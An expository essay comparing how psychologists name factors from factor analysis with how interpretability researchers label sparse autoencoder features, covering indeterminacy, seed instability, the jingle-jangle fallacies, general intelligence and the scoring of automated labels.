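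Gray still had to name the axes after choosing them. According to Pickering and Corr, he repeatedly admitted that "impulsivity" was an ad hoc choice. He took an old circular diagram of temperaments and drew a line from "anxious" to "carefree". The line at right angles to it ran roughly from "impulsive" to "thoughtful", but he could just as well have labeled it "optimistic" to "careful". "Impulsivity" is a poor name for a reward system because getting a reward often takes planning and restraint.

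By 2008, Pickering and Corr thought the evidence favoured extraversion as the trait linked to the reward system. That would move one axis back towards Eysenck's position while keeping Gray's explanation of it. Gray and Neil McNaughton separated fear from anxiety in 2000, and Pickering and Corr now call the other axis "punishment sensitivity".

### One factor with many sets of scores

A single factor has no second axis to rotate towards, but it leaves another question open: how high does each person score on it? The mathematician Edwin Wilson noticed in the 1920s that the factor model does not determine this, even when the loadings are known. The philosopher Kent Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, illustrates the problem with four test items that load 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on one factor. Each person has four known results but five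 unknown quantities, namely a score on the factor and a remainder for each item. Many different sets of scores therefore satisfy the model, and each has the form

f = f̂ + u

Here f̂ is the best estimate of the factor from the items, and u is an extra part that is uncorrelated with all of them. If the factor has a variance of 1, f̂ has a variance of R², the share of the factor's variance that the items can predict, and u has the remaining 1 − R². The model does not determine which u is correct, so the scores f̂ − u are as valid as f̂ + u. Their correlation is R² − (1 − R²), or 2R² − 1, which is the lowest possible between two valid sets of scores.

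If R² is 0.75, two valid sets of scores can correlate as low as 0.5. If R² is 0.5, they can be completely uncorrelated, so someone's score in one set doesn't help predict their score in the other. In Johnson's example, R² is 0.74 and the minimum is 0.48. For the six statements about green lights and tax returns, R² is 0.81 and the minimum is 0.63.

Testing more people does not reduce this uncertainty. Adding items can, but the new items may change the factor. Johnson imagines that the four items all involve mentally rotating objects, and a researcher adds a fifth about finding one's way around a town. The new factor might still be mental rotation, or it might be a broader spatial ability, and the data may never be enough to tell which.

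In 1996 the psychologist Michael Maraun argued that this indeterminacy undermines the usual way of naming factors. Many different variables meet the model's definition of a factor, so in his view there is no single thing for the name to refer to. Yet researchers talk as if the analysis had detected one hidden property, which they then identify from the loadings. Stanley Mulaik replied that scientific theories routinely go beyond their data, and that a factor's name expresses a hypothesis about a real variable, which researchers can test with further evidence.

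In reply, Mulaik justifies proposing a name but concedes that a good fit does not confirm it. Johnson also points out that one valid set of scores might imply that a small group of people has exceptional ability, while another implies that no such group exists.

### One factor, or two that affect each other

What looks like one factor may also be two. VanderWeele and Batty (2023), in *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects*, consider factors that influence each other over time:

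ηₜ = Bηₜ₋₁ + Wₜ

The factors at time t are ηₜ, the matrix B contains their effects on themselves and each other from one time to the next, and Wₜ represents new outside influences.

Suppose each person's anxiety stays constant, and their depression each month is the average of their depression and anxiety the month before. The gap between anxiety and depression halves each month, and after five months only 1/32 of it remains. People then differ in depression almost exactly as they differ in anxiety, so survey responses show one factor behind both sets of items. VanderWeele and Batty prove more generally that if the process settles down and the outside influences fade quickly enough, two factors can remain only if neither affects the other.

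They apply the result to two studies of real questionnaires. In 1993 Lisa Feldman concluded that self-report scales for anxiety and depression do not measure distinct moods and should be treated as measures of general negative mood. Norton and colleagues, drawing on 28 samples, later recommended using the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale as a measure of "general distress". But studies that followed people over time have found that anxiety makes later depression more likely, and that depression makes later anxiety more likely. Two distinct conditions that affect each other could produce the same single factor, so these surveys cannot show that anxiety and depression are the same condition.

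The proof's weakest assumption is that outside influences fade, since people can lose a job or a partner at any age. VanderWeele and Batty think the assumption is reasonable when most of the important influences come early in life. If depression keeps changing for reasons of its own, it will remain partly separate from anxiety. Even then, items can correlate because they share a factor or because one factor affects another, and researchers can't distinguish these explanations with a single survey. Surveying the same people repeatedly would help.

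### Different seeds, different features

SAEs have a problem similar to rotation. Their training starts from random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed. If an SAE simply revealed the features a language model uses, the seed should make little difference.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same texts in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then paired features between the two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if its similarity to its partner was at least 0.7 for both the direction that detects the feature and the one that rebuilds the activation.

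Only 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% for a larger SAE on a bigger model, Llama 3 8B. When the researchers compared SAEs trained with nine different seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared features had accurate labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its partner in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A team that had trained only the second SAE might not have had a Supreme Court feature to name.

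Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that some of this disagreement is like rotating the axes within a shared space. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. These unstable features differed individually from one SAE to the next, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space.

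To test whether this explanation could work, the researchers created artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. They also found the plane, but the 20 features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model has this cause.

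Removing unstable features also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even with four times as many unstable features removed. A label on a feature that recurs across seeds is therefore a better basis for claims about the model. Longer training helps only up to a point, since about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also states in its title that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

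Feature stability also depends on the design of the SAE. An older type that penalizes total activity had almost no unstable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, but it captured 83% of the variance instead of 89% at a similar level of sparsity. A researcher who wants reproducible names may have to accept a less complete description of the model.

The counterpart of factor scores in an SAE is its feature activations, and two SAEs with nearly the same dictionary can activate different features on the same token. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this can happen even if the dictionaries are identical and both SAEs reconstruct the model's activations equally well. In their tests on Pythia 160M, the matched directions of two standard SAEs had an average similarity of 0.81, but only about 40% of the features active in either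 SAE on a given input were active in both. Two teams could therefore agree that a "deception" feature exists but disagree about whether it is active in a particular conversation.

### Larger dictionaries split and merge features

A researcher also chooses how many features an SAE has, much as a psychologist chooses how many factors to keep. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight GPT-2 SAEs that ranged in size from 768 to 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured how the reconstruction error changed. The error fell when a feature added information that the smaller SAE lacked and rose when it duplicated something already there.

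Both cases were common. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure". Other features were more specific versions of existing ones. In earlier work by Anthropic, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three features in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

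Features can also merge. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might have six features and describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, and use only "blue square". The larger SAE needs fewer active features per input, so its sparsity penalty is lower, even though it has found no new colour or shape.

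Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of a large one. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. These parts resembled features from smaller SAEs. The decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, but a language model given only the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

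Both "Einstein" and "German scientist" can be accurate labels, but the first suggests that the model stores Einstein as a unit, and the second that it assembles him from more general concepts. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that suits the task. A claim that a model "has" a certain concept as a basic unit should therefore hold at more than one size.

### Concepts that need several directions

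Some concepts do not fit on a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days of the week in a loop and colours on a curved surface. When they gradually moved an activation from the average position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's answers also changed gradually. This suggests that the model uses the shape to produce its answers.

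An SAE can represent such a loop with a few features that serve as axes for the whole loop, or with many features that each cover a small part of it. In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found an untidy mixture of the two. They suggest that this helps explain why SAEs trained with different random seeds learn different features, since several sets of features can describe the same shape equally well.

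If the seven days lie evenly around a circle, a feature pointing at Wednesday would have a similarity of 1 with Wednesday and 0.62 with Tuesday and Thursday, so a labeller might call it "Wednesday" or "midweek". Another SAE might have a feature pointing halfway between Wednesday and Thursday, with a similarity of 0.90 to both. Neither feature's label would reveal that the model represents the week as a cycle. Bhalla and colleagues recommend looking for groups of features that tend to fire together or exclude each other, and warn that interpreting a feature alone can produce a spurious meaning.

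### What would make dimensions identifiable

A dimension is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer, apart from trivial differences such as the order of the features. Sparsity gives SAEs an advantage over factor analysis here. Suppose an activation lies along one feature's direction with strength 1. An SAE that has that direction uses one active feature, for a penalty of 1. An SAE whose axes are 45 degrees off uses two features at 0.71 each, for a penalty of 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but training favours the first because its penalty is lower. Correlations between questionnaire items give no comparable reason to choose one set of axes over another.

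Sparsity guarantees a unique description only if the features are also distinct enough. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains a classic condition based on the spark of a dictionary, which is the size of the smallest set of dictionary directions in which one is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than 2m, no activation has two different exact descriptions with at most m features each. Among any three directions in a plane, at least one is a weighted sum of the other two, so 20 features in one plane have a spark of at most 3. The condition then guarantees a unique description only when a single feature is active at a time.

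That condition applies when the dictionary is already known, and recovering the dictionary takes further assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that recovery is possible if, among other things, each data point contains no more than a fixed number of features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that much of this theory assumes a particular process generated the data. The guarantees don't apply if a language model's activations are not really sparse sums of separate features, and the way models represent the days of the week suggests that some are not.

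Nelson and colleagues ask only whether two training runs agree, which researchers can check without knowing the true features. They prove that the runs will nearly agree if the reconstruction is accurate, the data are varied enough, features that occur together point in distinct directions, and no two features always occur together. They then modify a standard SAE step by step to meet these conditions. The table gives the overlap between the active features of two runs, where 1 means complete agreement.

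| Version of the SAE | Artificial data | Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Features can also be negative | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Also penalises similar directions | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Also uses a more powerful encoder | 1.00 | 0.38 |

On artificial data made of sparse features, the final version's features were almost perfectly reproducible. On a real language model, they were slightly less reproducible than the standard SAE's, even though the final version reconstructed the activations best. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to train.

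Psychologists have to add their own assumptions. They can fix the rotation by deciding in advance that certain items have zero loadings on certain factors, and rule out causal effects between factors if they have good grounds to. Interpretability researchers can study causes more easily than psychologists, who can't set a person's anxiety to zero and leave everything else unchanged. These researchers can write texts in which one concept appears without the other, or change an activation directly and see what the model does.

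Even an identifiable dimension can have several plausible names, as the single factor behind the six statements did.

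## How names have misled psychologists

A badly chosen name does harm when someone draws a conclusion from it. Psychologists have criticized each other for this for more than a century, and they have terms for the main errors. The broadest is the naming fallacy, taking a factor's label as evidence of what the factor is. Norman Cliff, who worked on statistical methods in psychology, called it the "nominalistic fallacy" in 1983 and warned that naming something does not mean that we understand it, or even that we have named it correctly.

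### Psychoticism without psychosis

In 1975 Hans and Sybil Eysenck published a questionnaire that measured a third trait, Psychoticism, alongside extraversion and neuroticism. Hans Eysenck believed that illnesses such as schizophrenia lie at the far end of a dimension on which everyone has a position, and the name reflected that theory. But most of the items concern other things, such as whether good manners matter to you, whether you would take drugs with strange effects, and whether you enjoy practical jokes that hurt people. Someone could score high just by being rude, reckless and unkind.

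If the name "Psychoticism" were right, high scorers should develop psychosis more often than other people. In 1994, Loren Chapman, Jean Chapman and Thomas Kwapil reported a ten-year follow-up of students who had filled in the scale. High scorers did not have a raised rate of psychosis, but students who had scored high on two other scales, about distorted perceptions and magical beliefs, did. High Psychoticism scores go with low Agreeableness, low Conscientiousness and antisocial behaviour. Marvin Zuckerman called much the same dimension "impulsive unsocialized sensation seeking", which is clumsy but describes the items much better.

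The original name still shaped what people concluded. Artists tend to score fairly high on the scale, and Eysenck took this as support for the old idea that genius is related to madness. Under Zuckerman's name, the same result would mean that artists tend to be unconventional and impulsive, which would surprise few people.

Eysenck chose his name to fit a theory, but a scale's name can also become inaccurate by accident. In *Naming measurement instruments*, Rudnev describes how researchers define a concept, write items for it, and drop some after each trial. The remaining items may cover only one minor aspect of the concept, but the scale usually keeps its name. Rudnev, who now reads the items instead of trusting scale names, recommends naming a scale after the items that remain.

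### Masculinity as a national value

A name can fit some of the data and still bring in associations that the data do not support. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede compared what IBM employees in dozens of countries said they wanted from a job. Employees in some countries gave more weight to earnings, recognition, advancement and challenge, while those in others cared more about a good relationship with their manager, cooperation, job security and living in a pleasant area. Hofstede called the first end of this dimension "Masculinity" and the second "Femininity", partly because men and women at IBM differed on these goals. Japan scored 95 for Masculinity and Sweden scored 5.

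Readers who hear that Japan is a highly "masculine" country will probably expect something about the position of women. Hofstede's definition of the dimension includes gender roles, but the job goals used to score it do not measure them. People in a country could value career success and expect it equally of both sexes. The GLOBE project, a later comparison of national cultures, measured assertiveness and gender equality on separate scales, so researchers could check whether the two are correlated.

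Some American textbooks avoided the word "masculinity" by writing about "quantity of life" and "quality of life". In 2023 Hofstede Insights, the consultancy that publishes the country scores, renamed the dimension "Motivation towards Achievement and Success". It kept the abbreviation MAS, but now describes countries as "decisive" or "consensus-oriented" instead of masculine or feminine. Many academic papers still use the old name. The new name removes the reference to gender, but it makes Sweden's low score suggest that Swedes have little motivation to succeed. The original answers showed only that they ranked other goals higher.

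### Same name, different tests

In a 1904 textbook on mental measurement, Edward Thorndike described the jingle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two measures are the same because they share a name. This mistake is easy to make with "Agreeableness", which names a factor in both the five-factor and six-factor models, and with some tests that schools and clinics use.

*The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* concerns two standard tests of "reading comprehension", the Wechsler Individual Achievement Test's comprehension subtest and the Nelson-Denny Reading Test. In two earlier studies by the same researchers, scores on the two tests correlated at only 0.21 and 0.15, which means they shared about 4% and 2% of their variance. The participants were average to very skilled readers, and leaving out weak readers tends to lower correlations between reading tests. Even so, the correlations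 are so low that finding an effect on "reading comprehension" with one test gives little reason to expect it with the other.

Researchers can test for a jingle fallacy by comparing two factor models. In *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*, one model put six "attention control" tasks on a single factor, and the other put the three traditional tasks on one factor and the three newer tasks on another. The second model fitted clearly better, both when people first took the tasks and when they took them again. The two factors were correlated, but a person's standing on one does not determine their standing on the other.

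Such tests are less common than tests for the opposite mistake. *Beyond redundancy* attributes this partly to the available tools, since factor analysis and tests of discriminant validity are good at showing that two scales are redundant. It warns that researchers who look only for redundancy may dismiss concepts that really differ as duplicates.

### Grit and conscientiousness

Truman Kelley named the opposite mistake, the jangle fallacy, in 1927. He objected that psychologists treated "intelligence" and "achievement" as separate things when tests of the two overlapped heavily. A more recent candidate is grit, which Angela Duckworth and colleagues introduced in 2007 as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. Many psychologists suspected it was conscientiousness under a more appealing name.

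To compare two scales fairly, researchers have to allow for measurement error, which makes any correlation look smaller than it is. Charles Spearman worked out the standard correction in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of scale 1 × reliability of scale 2)

*Much ado about grit* (2017), a meta-analysis by Marcus Credé and colleagues, combined 88 samples totaling 66,807 people. Corrected for random error in the scales, the correlation between grit and conscientiousness was 0.84, so the two share about 71% of their variance.

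The overlap is greater still for one half of grit. Schmidt, Lechner and Danner (2020), in *New wine in an old bottle?*, gave about 1,200 German adults separate scales for the two parts of grit and for three parts of conscientiousness. After correction for unreliability, Perseverance, with items such as "I am a hard worker", correlated 0.94 with Productiveness, with items about being efficient and getting things done. The researchers had set 0.95 as the point at which they would treat two scales as the same. The reliabilities were 0.57 and 0.73, which implies an uncorrected correlation of only about 0.61. With such a large correction and such short scales, the exact figure is uncertain.

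The other half of grit, consistency of interest, was easier to distinguish from conscientiousness. Its highest correlation with any part of conscientiousness was 0.81, with Responsibility. But Credé and colleagues found that consistency was the weaker predictor of achievement, while perseverance helped to explain academic performance even after they controlled for conscientiousness. So perseverance, the stronger predictor, is also the half that nearly duplicates an older scale. It probably adds to the prediction because broad conscientiousness scales also include tidiness, which may matter less for grades than hard work. A scale of Productiveness alone might predict grades as well as perseverance does.

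The new name also made it easier to skip comparing grit with conscientiousness. Duckworth said that grit "beats the pants off" older measures, but Nautilus' *The Weak Case for Grit* points out that in many of her examples, either nobody had made that comparison or grit had done worse than traditional measures. If the scale had been called "Conscientiousness, short form", a reviewer would probably have asked for the comparison at once.

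Cases like this are probably common. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) cites a count of more than 38,000 constructs in one database of psychological tests. In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement* (2025), Wulff and Mata used a language model to compare the names and item wording of 459 personality scales. They found 340 pairs with similar names but dissimilar items, and 164 with dissimilar names but similar items. For example, one "orderliness" scale is about leaving a mess in one's room, and another is about disliking routine.

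These pairs are candidates, and their number depends on how similar the researchers require two scales to be. The model compares meanings, and its predictions of how scales correlate in people's answers were good but far from perfect (about 0.63 on data it had not seen in training). Wulff and Mata also found that correcting one error can create the other. If researchers give a broad group of scales one name, they remove jangle but put dissimilar scales under the same name. If they split the group, similar scales can end up with different names.

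### General intelligence as a summary or a cause

Reification means treating a statistical summary as a thing that exists and causes behaviour. *Psychometrics is not measurement* (Uher, 2021) argues that psychologists are especially prone to it because they study the mind with everyday words and concepts, which are themselves products of the mind. The longest dispute about reification concerns general intelligence.

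Spearman noticed in 1904 that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. He proposed that every test score reflects one factor common to all the tests, plus something specific to that test. This fit his correlations well, and he called the common factor general intelligence, or g. By 1927 he was comparing g to a mental energy that drives many separate engines. The correlations support the claim that one number can summarize much of how people differ on the tests, but they do not show that the number measures an ability, let alone an energy.

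Stephen Jay Gould made reification a central charge of his 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man*. He argued that any set of positively correlated tests yields a large first factor, whatever the reason for the correlations. He also pointed out that Louis Thurstone had rotated the axes and found several separate abilities where Spearman had found g. John Carroll, among others, replied that Thurstone's abilities are themselves correlated, so a general factor reappears when researchers analyse them. This answers the point about rotation well, but it doesn't answer Gould's first point, because the general factor still only restates that the correlations are positive.

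Defenders of g then appeal to evidence from outside the tests. Ian Deary and colleagues reported in 2007 that, among more than 70,000 English children, g at age 11 correlated 0.81 with a general factor of national exam results at 16. In 2010, Claire Haworth and colleagues estimated from combined data on 11,000 pairs of twins that genetic differences account for 41% of the variance in general ability at age nine and 66% at 17. These results make it hard to dismiss g as a meaningless artefact, but they don't necessarily show that it is a single thing.

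Revelle's *The seductive beauty of latent variable models* gives an example of a scale that predicts well without measuring a single trait. The scale combines five questions about activities such as repair work and shovelling snow with five about activities such as ironing and dusting. The two sets were almost uncorrelated, and a general factor explained only 15% of the variance in the combined scores. Each set alone correlated between 0.5 and 0.6 with gender, but the combined scale correlated 0.74.

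Heritability doesn't show that a factor is a single thing, either. Revelle analysed 19 body measurements from the US Air Force, including arm length, weight and chest size, and found a general factor, much as with ability tests. One could call it "bigness". Body size is highly heritable, but bigness is a summary of the measurements, not a cause of long arms. Genes, nutrition and whatever else makes people large act on the body's parts.

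Godfrey Thomson proposed one alternative to a single cause in 1916. He suggested that each test draws on many small, independent mental units, and that tests correlate because they share some of them. If every test used a random half of the units, the tests would correlate at about 0.5 on average, and a factor analysis would find g.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another alternative, the mutualism model, in 2006. In it, separate abilities help each other grow:

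dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢxᵢ(Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ)/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ is its rate of growth, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach on its own. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. A child with a larger vocabulary, for instance, may find it easier to follow explanations and so learn to reason better. When growth stops, each ability has reached

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Suppose four abilities have uncorrelated Ks with equal variance, and every M is 0.2. Every pair of final abilities then correlates at 0.67. A one-factor model fits these correlations perfectly, with a loading of 0.82 for each ability, even though the abilities have no common cause. If genes affect the four Ks, the factor will also be heritable. As with anxiety and depression, a single round of testing can't distinguish one common cause from several abilities that affect each other.

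Other evidence might distinguish mutualism from Spearman's model. In the mutualism example, a change that raised one ability's K by 3 points would eventually raise that ability by 3.75 points and each of the others by 1.25. In Spearman's model, improving what is specific to one test does not improve performance on the others. Rogier Kievit and colleagues followed 785 adolescents and young adults and reported in 2017 that those with better vocabulary gained more in reasoning, and those with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary, as mutualism predicts. But studies that train people on one mental task usually find little improvement on very different ones, which counts against strong links between abilities, at least over the few weeks that most training lasts.

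Revelle concludes that factors are "convenient fictions". Replication Index's *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024) objects that a variable can be real even if nobody observes it directly, just as radioactivity existed before Geiger counters. The comparison is partly fair, but physicists can detect radiation in several independent ways, while the evidence for g as a single cause comes mostly from the correlations it is supposed to explain.

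Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden take a position between these two. They argue that latent variable models make sense only if the variable is real, and that this variable can cause differences between people. But they deny that a model of such differences describes what happens inside any one person. On this view, g might help explain why one student outscores another, but it would not follow that a student solves a problem by using g.

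The word "intelligence" makes this distinction easy to miss. For much of the twentieth century, average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade, so someone with an average score in 1930 would score about 82 by the standards of 1990. If the score is read as an amount of intelligence, people in 1930 were on average much less intelligent than people in 1990. Hood (2016), in *Disambiguating Latent Variables*, blames an equivocal understanding of g for paradoxical conclusions about this rise. If g describes only differences among people who take the same tests at the same time, we can infer little from it about the abilities of earlier generations.

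### Questionnaires about nothing

All these names belonged to items that meant something. In 2017 Andrew Maul tested whether the items had to be meaningful. He took an existing questionnaire on whether people can change their intelligence and replaced "intelligence" with "gavagai", a word the philosopher W. V. Quine invented to show how hard it is to work out what an unknown word refers to. Participants rated statements such as "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are".

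Maul then ran the usual checks. One was Cronbach's α, a common estimate of reliability, which for k standardized items with an average correlation of r is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Researchers often treat a Cronbach's alpha of 0.7 or 0.8 as good enough. The eight gavagai items reached 0.91, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between items. Two factors explained 99% of the variance that the items had in common. Total scores correlated 0.41 with the original intelligence questionnaire, and weakly but significantly with agreeableness and openness. Researchers use correlations like these as part of the evidence that a scale relates to other traits.

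In a second study, the items were strings of placeholder Latin, and in a third, they were just numbers next to the response options. Both questionnaires had an α of 0.96, and a single factor explained 92% of the common variance in one and 98% in the other. Maul concluded that researchers should expect such results from almost any survey and not count them as evidence that a scale measures what its name suggests. Interpretability researchers have run a similar control by training SAEs on random networks.

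Mijke Rhemtulla, Denny Borsboom and Riet van Bork replied that this was not a failure of factor analysis, which describes how answers vary together and is not designed to establish what the items mean. They also suspected that each participant had given "gavagai" their own meaning. If so, each person should answer eight versions of the same question similarly.

Arias et al. (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, checked this by repeating the first study with 610 Americans and then asking what they had taken the word to mean. About four in five had given it a meaning.

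| Meaning given to "gavagai" | People | Cronbach's α | Correlation with the intelligence questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 77 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Personality | 109 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Something else | 310 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Nothing | 114 | 0.55 | 0.21 |

The reply was largely right about this questionnaire. People who gave "gavagai" a meaning answered consistently, and those who read it as "intelligence" in effect filled in the original questionnaire twice. The overall correlation of 0.54 combined these groups and described none of them well. A researcher who saw only the totals and named the factor "belief in changeable gavagai" would have put several different beliefs under one name.

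This explanation works less well for items that contain no meaningful words, so Arias et al. ran a second study with 548 people. Participants rated how well three sets of seven items described them: invented adjectives such as "cethonit" and "wirington", real adjectives describing extraversion, and statements that earlier researchers had chosen to be unrelated to each other. The unrelated statements produced no factor, which shows that the method does not find a factor in every set of items. The invented adjectives had an α of 0.89 and fitted a one-factor model almost perfectly, and better than the extraversion adjectives did.

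Arias et al. then compared the one-factor model with a model of separate groups, each with its own way of answering. For the invented adjectives, three groups fitted much better than one factor. About 41% of participants mostly chose "very inaccurate", 8% mostly chose the midpoint, and 51% spread their answers across the scale, though not at random. These are different ways of using a rating scale, and they have no natural order from less to more of some trait. For extraversion, the one-factor model fitted better than the groups, which were people with low, moderate and high scores.

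The comparison therefore distinguished the two questionnaires, which α and the fit of the one-factor model had not done. It worked because Arias et al. tested the factor against a specific rival explanation.

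## How SAE features are labelled and how labels are scored

Psychologists seldom score the names they give to factors, but interpretability researchers score the labels of SAE features because language models write thousands of them, too many for people to check. A label such as "harmful requests" can mean that the feature fires only on harmful requests, that it fires on every harmful request, or that it makes the model treat a request as harmful. The usual scores mostly test the first of these.

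### From examples to a label and a score

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard procedure in 2023 for single neurons, and other researchers soon applied it to SAE features. Researchers run the language model being studied over a large body of text, record where the feature fires, and keep the strongest examples. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, for example, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) searched 2 million tokens and kept 15 passages per feature, ten of which were the strongest. In the standard procedure, a language model then reads such passages and writes a short explanation of what they share. Finally, a language model acting as judge sees the explanation but not the activations and tries to predict where the feature fires.

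*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three common versions of the judge's task. In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. This takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use simpler tests. In detection, the judge picks out the passages that contain an activating token. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the marks are in the right places. Fuzzing is a stricter test of whether the label identifies where the feature fires. If a feature fires only on the word "pursuant", the label "legal documents" could do well at detection, but the judge could not tell from it which word to expect.

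Researchers often report detection and fuzzing results as an AUROC, the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI warned that a high prediction score doesn't show whether a label captures what a neuron does or only something correlated with it, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out. A label that captures only something correlated may fail on different text.

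### A label that fits only the strongest examples

Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 of 100,000 passages. The labeller sees a few passages where the feature fires most strongly, all about wedding cakes, and labels it "wedding cakes".

| Activation | Passages | About wedding cakes |
|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 50 | 48 |
| 4 to 8 | 150 | 60 |
| Below 4 | 800 | 40 |

Suppose a feature labelled "wedding cakes" fires on 1,000 passages. A researcher tests the label by giving a judge the 50 passages where the feature fires most strongly and 50 random ones where it is silent. The judge predicts that the feature fires on passages that mention wedding cakes, and gets 98 of the 100 right. If the researcher instead draws the 50 active passages at random from all 1,000, only about seven will mention wedding cakes, and the judge will get about 57 right, barely better than guessing. The other active passages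 might be about christenings and retirement parties, in which case "celebrations" would be a better label. The Golden Gate Bridge feature has a milder version of this problem, since it also fires weakly on other landmarks.

The label could also fail in the opposite direction, by describing passages on which the feature does not fire. Suppose the collection contains another 222 passages about wedding cakes on which the feature is silent, so that it fires on only 148 of 370 such passages, or 40%. Neither test is likely to reveal this, because only 222 of the 99,000 silent passages are about wedding cakes, and a random sample of 50 has about one chance in ten of including any of them.

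### Does new text that fits the label trigger the feature?

Tian and colleagues measured this second kind of failure, which they call low sensitivity. They gave a language model the 15 example passages for a feature and asked it to write ten new ones of the same kind. Sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which the feature fires. They left the label out of the prompt because otherwise they could not have told a bad label from an unreliable feature. In early trials, adding an automatically written label had made the new passages less likely to trigger the feature, which is evidence that a model can learn more from the examples than from a summary of them. The researchers suspected that the labels were sometimes too general.

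They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features they tested did well. But of the 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 (2%) on at most a fifth. Across all 2,061 features tested, the correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

The new passages might have been poor imitations, so the researchers asked people to compare them with the originals without knowing which was which. The annotators judged 79% of the passages that had failed to trigger a feature "indistinguishable" from its examples, compared with 83% of real examples, so poor imitation is unlikely to explain the failures.

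The 6% figure may still understate the problem. The researchers excluded rare features and those that stopped firing when they shortened the passages. This removed 79% of the sampled features and probably favoured simple ones. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature stops firing where a more specific one takes over. For example, a "maths" feature might not fire on algebra because the SAE has a separate "algebra" feature.

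Low sensitivity matters most when researchers conclude that a concept is absent because its feature did not fire. If a feature labelled "harmful requests" fires on a conversation, and its past examples were all harmful requests, that is some evidence that the conversation contains one. But if the feature has a sensitivity of 0.2 and does not fire, that is very weak evidence that the conversation contains no harmful request.

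### What the feature does to the output

A feature's effect on a model's output can differ from what activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) therefore tests whether a label describes the inputs that activate the feature and whether it describes the feature's effect on the output. Labels based on top-activating examples can miss this effect because the labeller never sees it. The study proposes two methods that use the output. These often gave more abstract descriptions than input-based methods, and combining the two kinds of method gave the best results on both tests. In some cases, the combined descriptions suggested a meaning that neither suggested alone.

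Steering a model to write more formally requires a feature that produces formal writing, and a feature that only activates on formal text may not help.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read a feature's effect on the output from the model's weights, without collecting any texts. They multiply the direction that the feature adds to the activation by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are the ones the feature directly promotes. They can do the same with the input side of the feature to see which tokens it responds to.

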